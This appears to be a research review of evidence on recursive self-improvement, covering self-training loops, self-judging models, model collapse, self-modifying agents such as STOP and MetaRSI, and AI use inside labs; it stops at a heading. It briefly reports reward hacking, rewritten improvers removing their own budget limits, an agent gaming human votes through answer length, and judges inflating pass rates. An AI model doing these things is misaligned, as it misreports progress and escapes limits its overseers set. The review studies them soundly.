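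Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, met the same difficulty with a simulated robot arm. Their agent could change only the text its language model read, which included rules and facts for the robot's tasks and, at a higher level, instructions for writing better rules. The product gain was clear, as rules from five runs let the agent pass 18 to 42 more of 99 held-out trials than the original text did. The loop also rewrote its own instructions for writing rules, after the researchers required that these not mention anything specific to the robot. In fresh runs from the same start, the rewritten instructions produced better results than the old ones, but with three runs for each version the difference could have been chance.

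Many researchers instead run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one, and compare the final systems. This is the right test of whether letting the improver change leads to a better final system, which may be the more useful question for an engineer. It does not establish that the later improver is better than the earlier one, because after the first few rounds the two runs are working on different systems. One lucky early edit might lead the run with the changing improver to a system that any improver could easily develop further. That run would then produce the better final system, even though a swap test at the end might show no difference between the improvers.

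### What published studies report

Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how often researchers run such tests. They searched a preprint server on 17 October 2026 and found 173 records. They then removed surveys, theoretical papers, position papers and others that did not run and evaluate a loop, which left 114 studies. Of these, 90 called their own loop recursive self-improvement, and the table gives the results for those 90.

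| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some test beyond the tasks used for development | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Held-out test, on tasks that played no part in any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Comparison with another method on an equal budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Independent test results from two or more full runs of the loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Swap test with equal budgets, among studies that claim a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

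The drop from 90% to 60% occurred because some researchers used the test tasks to choose which version to report, some held out only part of their test, and some did not explain how they kept their test tasks separate. Only 17 of the 90 studies included a control, such as shuffled feedback, to measure directly how much of the apparent gain comes from selection alone.

Biased graders are mainly a risk in open-ended work, such as writing, where no program can check the answer. In the 65 studies on checkable tasks, most final tests relied on running code, simulations or known answers. Of the other 25 studies, whose tasks were at least partly open-ended, only one relied on human raters alone for its final test. In 14 of the 90 studies, the system could change its own verifier or standards, and eight of those reported no fixed external reference to control the changes. If the standard changes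 during a run, scores from different rounds are not comparable.

Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported a related comparison, and the new process did better in 22 of those. Only four of the comparisons were matched swap tests. Three of these favoured the later improver, and one, from a system called STOP, gave mixed results. Of the other 19 comparisons, seven were between an evolving improver and a frozen one, three were swap tests that didn't state that the budgets were equal, and nine were of some other kind, such as with a different method. None of the 23 comparisons measures compounding, which would take a series of swap tests showing that the advantage of each new improver keeps growing.

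The percentages are less exact than they look, because an AI assistant read the papers and proposed the codes, and human coders checked only part of its work. In one check, a person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader, who didn't know which codes came from whom, settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the human coder in 174 cases and with the AI-assisted coding in three. Among the 22 studies in this sample that described their own loop as recursive self-improvement, 45% reported a held-out test and 14% reported independent results from two or more full runs. Chen, Zhu and Zheng revised their coding rules afterwards, but they still think the full census overcounts studies with held-out tests. The true share is probably below 60%.

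The figure of 4 out of 26 is more reliable, because an independent coder also coded all the improver comparisons. The numbers are still small, and the statistical interval around 15% runs from 6% to 34%. The search also missed research that describes similar loops under other names, and any work that companies haven't published. To partly make up for these gaps, the census includes 20 well-known studies of self-improvement selected by another survey, most of which the search had not found. Eight of these claim a better improver, and again only STOP, which appears in both groups, ran a matched swap test.

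The census records what researchers reported, so it counts a study as lacking a swap test if the study does not mention one. For 19 of the 26 claims, nobody has published a comparison of an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point, so the published evidence does not show whether the later improver is better, worse, or no different.

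## Models trained on their own output

Many self-improvement loops train a model on its own output. Training on all of that output would add no information about the world, so the information has to come from elsewhere. It usually comes from a verifier that checks the output, such as the rules of a game, a list of correct answers or a program that runs code. Gains tend to stop when the checks no longer add new information, or when the model learns to pass them without getting better at the task.

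### AlphaZero

AlphaZero started from random play, with no knowledge of chess, shogi or Go beyond their rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability *p* for each possible move, along with an estimate *v* of the final result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
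2. A search simulates many continuations. It concentrates on moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet tried often, and it returns an improved probability π for each move.
3. The program plays both sides of a game, choosing moves according to π. When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

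(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²,

and the next games use the updated network.

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second, summed over the possible moves, is large when the network gave little weight to moves that the search preferred. The last term keeps the parameters small.

The network learns from both the search and the results of finished games. The rules are a perfect verifier because applying them takes almost no computation and gives the correct result for every finished game, however good the losing side's position looked.

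A program that beats itself may still lose to others, so Silver and colleagues also had theirs play a 100-game match against a leading program in each game.

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. That speed depended on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks.

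The search, the training formula and the network design stayed the same throughout, with almost identical settings for all three games. The games also limit how much a program can improve. Most experts believe perfect play in chess leads to a draw, so a program that plays almost perfectly has little left to learn from winning and losing.

### Training on answers that pass a check

Few tasks outside games have complete rules, but many have known answers. *STaR* (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) uses these to teach a language model to reason:

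1. The model sees a few worked examples and then writes step-by-step reasoning for many other problems.
2. The loop keeps the reasoning that ends in the correct answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, it receives the correct answer and tries to write reasoning that leads there.
4. The model trains on both sets of reasoning, and the process starts again.

*Generative Reward Models* (2024) points out that this filter needs correct answers but no human-written reasoning. ReST-EM, a later method, works in much the same way on a larger scale. Schröder (2026) notes in *The Frontier Must Grow* that both methods train the original model again in each round, using the filtered answers, so errors in the weights do not carry over directly.

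The answer key shows only whether a final answer is right, which limits both methods. If a model never answers correctly, the loop has nothing to keep. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early language model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic. The loop also keeps bad reasoning when a guess happens to be correct, which is half the time on yes-or-no questions.

Gains from training on a fixed set of problems also run out. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) trains a model to write spreadsheet formulas by self-play fine-tuning, in which the model trains against its own previous version. On a test from outside the training domain, the share of correct formulas rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over four rounds and then stayed at about 69%. The gains levelled off even though the improved model was generating better formulas for its own training, with exact matches rising from 71.4% to 76.1%. In theory,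 self-play fine-tuning ends when the model's output matches the original training data, because the model then has no difference left to learn from.

### Models that write their own problems

A loop that writes new problems takes longer to run out of them, but it needs correct answers to problems that nobody has solved before. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets these answers by running Python programs. One language model plays two roles. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program and records the output. As solver, it tries to work out one of the three parts (program, input or output) from the others, and Python checks its answer.

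Zhao and colleagues reward the proposer for problems that are hard but not impossible. The reward is 0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. For example, if the solver succeeds in two attempts out of eight, the proposer's reward is 0.75.

After this training, two models with 7 billion parameters scored 10.9 and 15.2 points higher on mathematics tests, although they had practised only on programming problems they had created themselves. The system also scored 1.8 points higher on average than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. The "zero data" in the paper's title means that the training used no such problems. The models had already learned from a great deal of human writing, and every correct answer came from Python.

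In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a loop depends on Python. Their model had to predict what its own programs would print. A filter admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran without error and printed the same output twice. In some runs they switched the filter off. They also varied the reward for predictions, giving it either for correct answers or for agreement among the model's own attempts.

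| Filter | Solver rewarded for | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| On | Correct predictions | 0.71 |
| On | Agreement with itself | 0.67 |
| Off | Correct predictions | 0.002 to 0.006 |
| Off | Agreement with itself | 0.002 to 0.007 |

The model's accuracy was about 0.14 before training, so training produced a large gain with the filter and a complete collapse without it. Without filtering, the pool filled with programs that had no single correct output, such as those whose output depended on chance. A solver rewarded for agreement then learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. With the filter, even this reward worked, because Python still determined which problems the model practised on.

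A partly working filter could hide the damage. When the filter let through 40% of the faulty programs, accuracy on the trained task fell to 0.004, but the average over several kinds of task was still slightly above its starting level.

Even with a strict filter, learning was fast only for about the first 160 training steps, then slowed and stopped after about step 440. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the pool, because so few were both valid and of suitable difficulty.

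*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) identifies another reason why long runs stall. Its model writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Rewarding the proposer for difficult problems led it to write needlessly complicated ones. Eventually more than 80% of its statements had conclusions made up of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems. The solver could prove many of the proposer's statements, but this practice did little to help it prove the targets.

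Self-Guided Self-Play adds a third copy of the model, which scores each new problem for clarity and relevance to a target that the solver has not yet proved. The problems then stayed similar to the targets, and the solver continued to prove new targets over 200 rounds. By then, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of about 3,300 targets than a 671-billion-parameter model had solved with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model, which had trained on the same targets and had eight attempts at each in every round, or about 1,600 per target. Still, Lean checked the proofs, so they are valid.

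In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) represent theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. They prove that if the network is well connected, a prover and a problem-writer that moves at random along the links can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. This result depends on assumptions about what a trained prover can do, and a larger collection of theorems may not contain deeper or more useful ones.

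### Models that judge their own answers

Many tasks have no answer key and no program that can check the result. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model therefore scores its own responses. It writes several responses to a request and is trained to prefer the ones it scored highly. The trained model then writes and scores the next round's responses. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model also judges its own judgements and is trained on the results to become a better judge.

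Chen, Wang and Qu call the self-rewarding method the first widely noticed training loop that was genuinely recursive. The judge helps improve the model and changes whenever the model does. But nothing outside the loop checks the judge, which is likely to share the model's misconceptions.

Training a model on its own output can help if the model recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work that describes self-improvement as "sharpening", which makes a model more likely to give answers to which it already assigned a high probability. Once the model has learned what it can this way, further training only makes it imitate itself.

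*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar limit. Repeated rounds of training, and practising on easy problems before hard ones, helped models solve more difficult logic puzzles. But the models often remained worse than ones trained with correct answers, and they did not reliably learn to solve much harder problems without outside feedback.

In Zhou's experiment, a model's judge passed more and more of its answers to school mathematics problems while their accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a longer version with five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy did not clearly change. To find the cause, Zhou kept the training method but rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval. The gap between pass rate and accuracy then barely changed, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points. Rewarding the judge's approval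 therefore caused the inflated pass rate.

When Zhou repeated the experiment with a model from another company, the pass rate became inflated in only three of five runs. Zhou also trained a model with a judge that first solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. This judge accepted almost no wrong answers throughout training, but the model's accuracy still hardly improved.

### Model collapse

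A training loop can also fail when no judge scores the outputs. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models degenerate when trained repeatedly on their own outputs, losing rare cases first. This degeneration is known as model collapse.

Rare cases can disappear by chance when each model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and each new model trains on 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, the next model never learns about the disease, so neither it nor any later model can write about it. If at least one does, there is a similar risk in the next generation. After ten generations, the chance that the disease has disappeared from the training data is about 84%, even if every model reproduces the frequencies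 in its training data perfectly.

Keeping real data prevents this kind of loss. If each training set also contains the original 1,000 sentences, one of which mentions the disease, the share of sentences mentioning it can never fall below one in 2,000. Chen, Wang and Qu conclude that purely closed loops degrade, but that no practical system has to be purely closed. They cite a theoretical result that a loop degrades if its share of outside information shrinks towards zero. Nobody has established how much outside information is enough to prevent this.

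Loops with a verifier receive outside information in every round, but they can still lose variety. With one common training rule, Bailey and colleagues' solver began to answer each problem in almost the same way at every attempt, so it solved most problems either always or never. The proposer gets no reward for such problems, so it stopped learning, and the loop did no better than training without a proposer. Chen, Wang and Qu also describe a study of models that write code, where the success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward came from an objective check.

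### How long the gains last

The number of useful rounds varies widely. *SCOPE* (2026) trains a model on open-ended tasks such as research and creative writing, using a second model that sets challenges and improves alongside it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe two related systems, ECG-RSI and DataFoundry.

| Loop | Rounds | Course of the gains |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-RSI | 3 | 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points on external tests |
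| DataFoundry | 3 | Best after two rounds; finance score then fell from 66.1 to 58.3 |
| *FormulaSPIN* | More than 4 | Level after the fourth round |
| *SCOPE* | 6 | 2.0, 2.2, 1.2 and 0.8 points, then 0.9 over the last two rounds together |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | 200 | Still solving new problems, on a curve heading for about 67% of them |

A round can involve a few hundred examples or tens of thousands, so counts of rounds are not directly comparable. Still, the longest run of gains had a proof checker as its verifier and a fresh supply of problems. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a similar pattern across the field, which they present as a qualitative impression, not a measured law. In their view, loops have achieved the most with proof checkers, less with tests that run code, less again with models as judges, and the least with a model's own confidence.

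Most of the evidence comes from tasks whose results a machine can check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* reports that more than two thirds of the self-improvement systems it surveyed rely on such a check, and that whether a field has a working self-improvement loop depends more on having one than on how good models already are at the work. Long runs of gains in formal mathematics are weak evidence that similar loops would work for tasks such as choosing research questions, where nobody has a comparable check.

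### Whether the improver gets better

Chen, Zhu and Zheng's five claims are product gain, accumulation, repeatability, improver gain and compounding. Schröder's November 2026 experiment tests several of them in one loop. A small language model writes programs in Lua, a simple programming language, and predicts each program's output four times without first writing out any reasoning. If any of the four predictions is wrong, the program and its true output join a pool. The original model then trains on the whole pool, and the resulting model writes the next batch. The pool held 300 programs after the first round, 900 after the second and 2,100 after the third.

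In four runs of this loop, the average score on a new exam of 2,340 programs rose over successive rounds from 8.3% to 8.7%, 13.8% and finally 16.7%. The new exam was an important safeguard because Schröder had tested three earlier designs on the old one, and none had met its targets. The old exam also contained only programs that the original model had failed to predict, so scores on it were almost bound to rise. The first round had seemed to produce a large gain on that exam.

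The original model already answered at least 47.3% of the new exam when allowed to reason in writing. Training therefore improved its quick predictions without taking it beyond what it could already work out.

To test whether the later models were better at creating training data, Schröder had the original model write and select 2,100 programs by itself, then trained another copy of the original model on them. This is close to a swap test, because both sides start from the same model and receive the same amount of data. The copy scored 14.6%, compared with 16.7% for the loop. The 2.1-percentage-point difference could be due to chance, since its statistical interval runs from −0.2 to 4.6, or to the loop's having used 57% more training steps.

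Bailey and colleagues found more encouraging evidence of improver gain. When they froze the proposer, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer could write, and the loop solved fewer targets than when the proposer kept learning. Letting part of the improver change therefore helped over the whole run, though this comparison was not a swap test.

Self-training loops have shown product gain, most convincingly in AlphaZero, which beat strong outside opponents. Schröder's runs also provide evidence of accumulation and repeatability, since all four improved in the second and third rounds, though not clearly in the first. The evidence for improver gain is one inconclusive comparison and one favourable test of a different question. None of these experiments demonstrates compounding, and in most loops with scores for each round, later rounds added less than earlier ones.

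## Agents that rewrite their own programs or train other models

In most self-training loops, a model's weights change while the procedure that changes them stays as people wrote it. An agent that can write software could edit the procedure too, because training code and harnesses are programs. Researchers have built agents that rewrite a harness and agents that train other models. Many of these systems clearly produce better agents or models, but few experiments test whether those agents or models are also better at making further improvements, and the results differ.

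### From proof to testing

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code. The machine starts from axioms that describe its code, its computer, its surroundings and its utility, a number that measures how well it achieves its purpose. While it does its ordinary work, it also searches for proofs about itself. It makes a rewrite only after proving that

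expected utility with the rewrite > expected utility without it.

The proof searcher is also code, so the machine could replace it too. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version was not achievable until powerful language-model agents appeared, and later systems relaxed the requirement for proof.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives an example of why proof is impractical. Even a seemingly certain improvement to a coding agent, such as a new tool for running tests, may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another, depending on the task and how the agent's language model was trained. Nobody has axioms from which to prove such facts about a language model, so later systems try a change and measure the result.

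Testing is weaker than proof because a test covers only its own tasks and may be noisy, whereas a proof would hold wherever its axioms do. A system that keeps only the changes that raise its score can also get stuck, because some good designs can be reached only through worse ones.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

To avoid getting stuck, Zhang and colleagues keep an archive of earlier agents instead of building only on the latest or the best. Each agent consists of a language model and a harness written in Python, and the loop has four steps:

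1. The loop picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which creates a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

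On each of two benchmarks, the loop began with one simple agent and created 80 more. The success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of faults in real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gained better tools for editing files, ways of handling long inputs, and a step for reviewing proposed solutions. Because testing was expensive, new agents first attempted just ten tasks, and only the promising agents attempted more.

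These scores come from the same benchmark that guided the choice of parents, so they are weaker evidence than scores from a held-out test would be. But Zhang and colleagues found that the new features also helped with other models, benchmarks and tasks, which is evidence of a product gain.

The language models' weights never changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote every modification. People set the benchmarks, the archive and the rule for choosing parents.

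As a control, Zhang and colleagues ran the loop with the original agent making every modification. The full system outperformed both this control and a version without an archive. Letting agents edit themselves therefore helped over the whole run, but the control does not establish that a late agent is better at improving agents than the original.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on coding benchmarks should also be better at improving itself, because editing its own harness is a coding task. This assumption is plausible but not always true. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite later work on self-modifying coding agents in which an agent's own score could differ from how well its descendants performed. That work produced the Huxley-Gödel Machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it as guiding its search by the performance of a whole line of descendants.

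Hyperagents, another successor, also lets agents edit the procedure that proposes changes. Liu and colleagues point out that the agents still cannot edit some of the rules for evaluating and accepting changes. Hyperagents' developers tested an evolved improver on new tasks, but they transferred it together with the agent it had been improving, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng do not count the experiment as a swap test.

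### STOP and MetaRSI: swap tests of the improver

A swap test gives an earlier and a later improver identical starting systems and equal budgets. The test is easier if the improver is a separate program. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues built such a program in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), two years before the Darwin Gödel Machine. Their first improver was a few lines of code that took a solution to a task, prompted a language model for several better versions, and returned the one with the highest score.

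To improve the improver, they gave it its own code as the solution to work on. In slightly simplified notation, round *t* was

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*),

where *I*ₜ is the improver after *t* rounds, *L* is the language model and *û* is the score for improvers. An improver's score was the average quality of the solutions it produced for an ordinary programming task.

The task was to write a program that predicted the labels of new strings of ten binary digits, given labelled examples. Each label showed whether a hidden selection of the string's digits contained an odd or even number of ones, and a few of the example labels were wrong. Zelikman and colleagues tested the improver from each round on new instances of the puzzle, always giving it the same starting program to improve. When GPT-4 did the rewriting, the average score over five runs rose in the first three rounds, but improvers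 rewritten by two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, did worse than the original.

Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers GPT-4 had produced after four rounds and tested it on five tasks it had not been developed for. The table gives the quality of the solutions.

| Task | Starting solution | First improver | Rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same puzzle without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |
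| Satisfying random logical formulas | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network in two (max-cut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The rewritten improver scored higher on all five, by 1.5 to almost 54 percentage points. It was chosen for its good results on the first puzzle, so an average run might produce a less useful improver.

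This is evidence of improver gain, but only on small programs. Zelikman and colleagues noted that an improver that is better at such tasks need not be better at improving itself. They also said that STOP was not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stayed the same. People chose the tasks, the scoring and the budgets. An early version stated the budget limits in an editable part of the improver, its instructions to the language model. Later rounds removed the limits, so Zelikman and colleagues moved them into the description of the score.

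*MetaRSI / RSI2* reports a swap test on a larger system, with a clearly positive result. Three components of MetaRSI improve an open model with 35 billion parameters. One turns the model's attempts at tasks into training examples, one edits its harness, and one trains its weights. A scheduler decides which component to use next and can rewrite the components' instructions. After each full cycle, a top-level agent revises the scheduler's instructions. The same 35-billion-parameter model plays all these roles, so the gains cannot come from a stronger model's advice.

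The first cycle raised the model's average score on four held-out benchmarks in coding, science and mathematics by 10.9 points. For the swap test, the researchers made two copies of the resulting system. Over five runs, the original improver added an average of 4.9 points to one copy's score, and the updated improver added an average of 7.2 to the other's. The updated improver did better on every benchmark, by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

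The researchers continued both versions for three more cycles.

| Version | Gain in cycle 2 | Gain in cycle 5 | Total gain after five cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improver updated | 7.2 | 1.4 | 26.2 |
| Original improver | 4.9 | 0.7 | 20.7 |

The updated version's lead grew throughout, but by 2.3 points in the second cycle and only 0.7 in the last, so it did not compound. From cycle 3 on, the two versions had different systems to improve, so those cycles are not swap tests. Both versions may also have slowed down because the easiest gains were gone.

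The swap test's equal budgets did not include the resources used to update the improver. People also set the final tests, the rule for releasing a new version and the top-level agent, which revises the scheduler. The system does not change any of these. The designers kept the tests out of its reach because a system that can edit its own measure of success can raise its score without getting better.

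MetaRSI's harness editing also works on models whose weights are not available. Six leading models each used it to revise their own harness for a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks. Their average score rose from 80.0 to 91.3 over three cycles, with the gains shrinking from 7.3 points to 2.8 and then 1.2. This shows that the revised harnesses performed better on the tasks, but the experiment did not compare how well different improvers revise a harness.

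### AIDE²: improving an agent that does AI research

Improving AI systems takes more than skill at programming puzzles, so AIDE², the system in which Srikanth and colleagues accepted seven of 99 rewrites, tests agents on AI research and development. In an inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code within a fixed dollar budget. Its tasks are training a model, solving a hard optimisation problem, or improving another agent's harness. In an outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. AIDE² accepts a rewrite if the new research agent's solutions beat the previous best on data that the research agent cannot see.

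The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778 over eight days, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that engineers had developed over two years. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on four held-out benchmarks. Some of the largest gains were on a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the tasks used to select the rewrites.

The accepted rewrites resemble changes a competent engineer would make. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final one kept several strategies going and switched between them when progress stalled. It also replaced the full record of past attempts with short summaries, which made its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter. Another new rule was meant to avoid choosing solutions with lucky scores, but it never changed a choice when the held-out runs were replayed.

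One rewrite repaired a faulty scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever a single one failed. The agent could perhaps have exploited the fault instead. Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on separate tasks that required agents to make small programs run faster, counting cases in which a speed-up in an isolated test did not carry over to real training runs. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the human-engineered agent, although the loop had never selected for less reward hacking.

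There is therefore strong evidence that the process produced a better agent, but weaker evidence that gains accumulated over successive rewrites, because the agent from step 47 beat the final one on two of the four held-out benchmarks. Rewrites were also accepted in two further runs, but the held-out tests covered only agents from the first run.

The human-engineered agent did all the rewriting during the eight days, so the improver did not change. Srikanth and colleagues put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop only afterwards, to compare it with the human-engineered agent, and they called the result inconclusive. The agent from step 47 approached its final score after about 20 steps and the human-engineered agent after about 40, but with so few runs this is only weak evidence that the former works faster.

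The language models stayed fixed, as in the other systems that edit only a harness. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the harness, and Gemini 3 Flash did the research tasks. People also chose the tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting rewrites.

### AlphaEvolve: a faster part in a large machine

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) improves algorithms and hardware designs, not its own harness. Gemini models write variants of a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the next round builds on the best ones. *MetaRSI / RSI2* describes the evaluator as fixed.

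Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini 23% faster, and that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. If that saved 1% of total training time, the routine originally took up about 5% of it, so speeding up the routine could not have saved more than about 5%.

AlphaEvolve is nonetheless unusual because its output went into training the model family it runs on. The faster routine is a clear product gain, but there would be an improver gain only if AlphaEvolve's work made a later Gemini model better than an earlier one at finding algorithms. A 1% saving makes the next model slightly cheaper to train and probably has only a tiny effect on that model's ability to find algorithms. People chose the routine, wrote the evaluator and deployed the result.

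### Agents that train other models

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a much larger part of model development than making one routine faster. Ten leading models received the same base model, a 30-billion-parameter system from NVIDIA that had learned to predict text but not to act as an assistant or even to end its answers. From 29 September to 5 October 2026, each agent could use 1,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and $300 of access to its own language model. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit.

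NVIDIA had made its own assistant from the same base model, so Huang and colleagues could measure progress on each benchmark as

100 × (agent's model − base model) / (NVIDIA's assistant − base model).

A value of 0 means a model is no better than the base model, and 100 means it is as good as NVIDIA's assistant. All ten agents produced a working assistant. The best, from GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap across 12 benchmarks, and the others closed between 32% and 57%. NVIDIA's assistant ran with its reasoning mode off, so it was not at its strongest.

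Visitors also compared answers without knowing which model had written them, and rated the best agent's model slightly below NVIDIA's. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. After an adjustment for length and formatting, the two models were level.

More computing did not bring better results. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after using 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred the model it produced to two others whose agents had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours. Many agents lost hours to memory errors, full disks and queues.

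In a second round, each agent received the votes on its model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models then came closer to NVIDIA's in the adjusted human ratings. The median benchmark gain was only 2 percentage points of the gap, although the best model went from 76% to 87%. Changes in human ratings were essentially unrelated to changes in benchmark scores. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged longer answers.

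The model that MiniMax M3.1 Flash had trained became more popular, but its score for complying with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Three other models became safer by the same measure. The agents' instructions did not mention safety, and each agent had only one run, so it is unclear whether the votes, the extra training or chance caused the change. The second round also gave the agents more time and computing power, so its gains may not be due to the feedback.

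RSI Arena shows a product gain in a task that normally takes a team of engineers. It does not test improver gain, because the agents trained a separate, smaller model that never took over their work. Huang and colleagues say closing the loop would require improved models to carry out the next round of research. People supplied the base model, the agents' harness, the budgets and the computing cluster, and they stepped in when the agents reserved memory in ways that left chips idle. The agents also relied heavily on public collections of training examples.

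*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can keep improving a model for several rounds. The agents could choose only the training data and a few settings, such as the learning rate. In each of five rounds, an agent searched a public library for data on mathematics, programming, science, medicine and finance, trained a small model on its selection, and saw the results on practice benchmarks. The final scores came from held-out tasks.

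The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, raised the held-out scores by an average of 2.3 points, or 9.2% relative to the starting scores. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6 points, and CheetahClaw with a DeepSeek model lost 0.3. These figures are for the round with the best practice scores, which was earlier than the last round in seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model. The agents also had trouble improving all the scores at once, and by the last round, mathematics scores had fallen below their starting level in all nine combinations.

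The largest gain was in medicine, where one base model's score rose from 23.7% to 38.5%. That model often failed to end its answers, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish them rather than from medical knowledge. Wang and colleagues also ran one model in different harnesses, and its average gain ranged from 0.2 to 4.3 points. A better harness can therefore make an agent much better at training other models. In this experiment, however, people supplied the harnesses, and no agent could change its own.

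## AI systems doing AI research inside companies

In RSI Arena and ParetoRSI-Gym, agents trained small models that never took over the agents' own work. AI companies have a more direct route to feedback, because their staff use the latest model to build the next one. Evidence about how much this helps comes from three kinds of measurement: inputs, such as how much code AI writes and how long agents run; task success, which is the share of research tasks that agents complete; and the pace of progress, which is how fast the company's models improve. Only the pace of progress bears directly on whether improvements compound, because agents could write all of a company's code and complete every task they received while its models improved no faster than before.

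### Code written and hours worked

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

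Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, started a discussion of what the eightfold rise in code output implies. If engineers used to spend half their time on code, and each line still needed as much planning and discussion as before, they could only double their output even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise therefore means that much of the new code comes with less planning and discussion. Some of it may be used to test more ideas, while the company finds good ones about as often as before.

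Staff estimates are also hard to interpret. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how their output with its best model compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR had also found in earlier research that it was difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

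*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, so eight hours spent on a failed attempt count as much as eight hours spent on a successful one. Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of "research output" for each day that people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in August and $2,400 in October. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown greatly over the same period.

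In OpenAI's data, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code in January. By August they were also monitoring many training runs and giving technical help, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what they wrote.

### How often agents succeed

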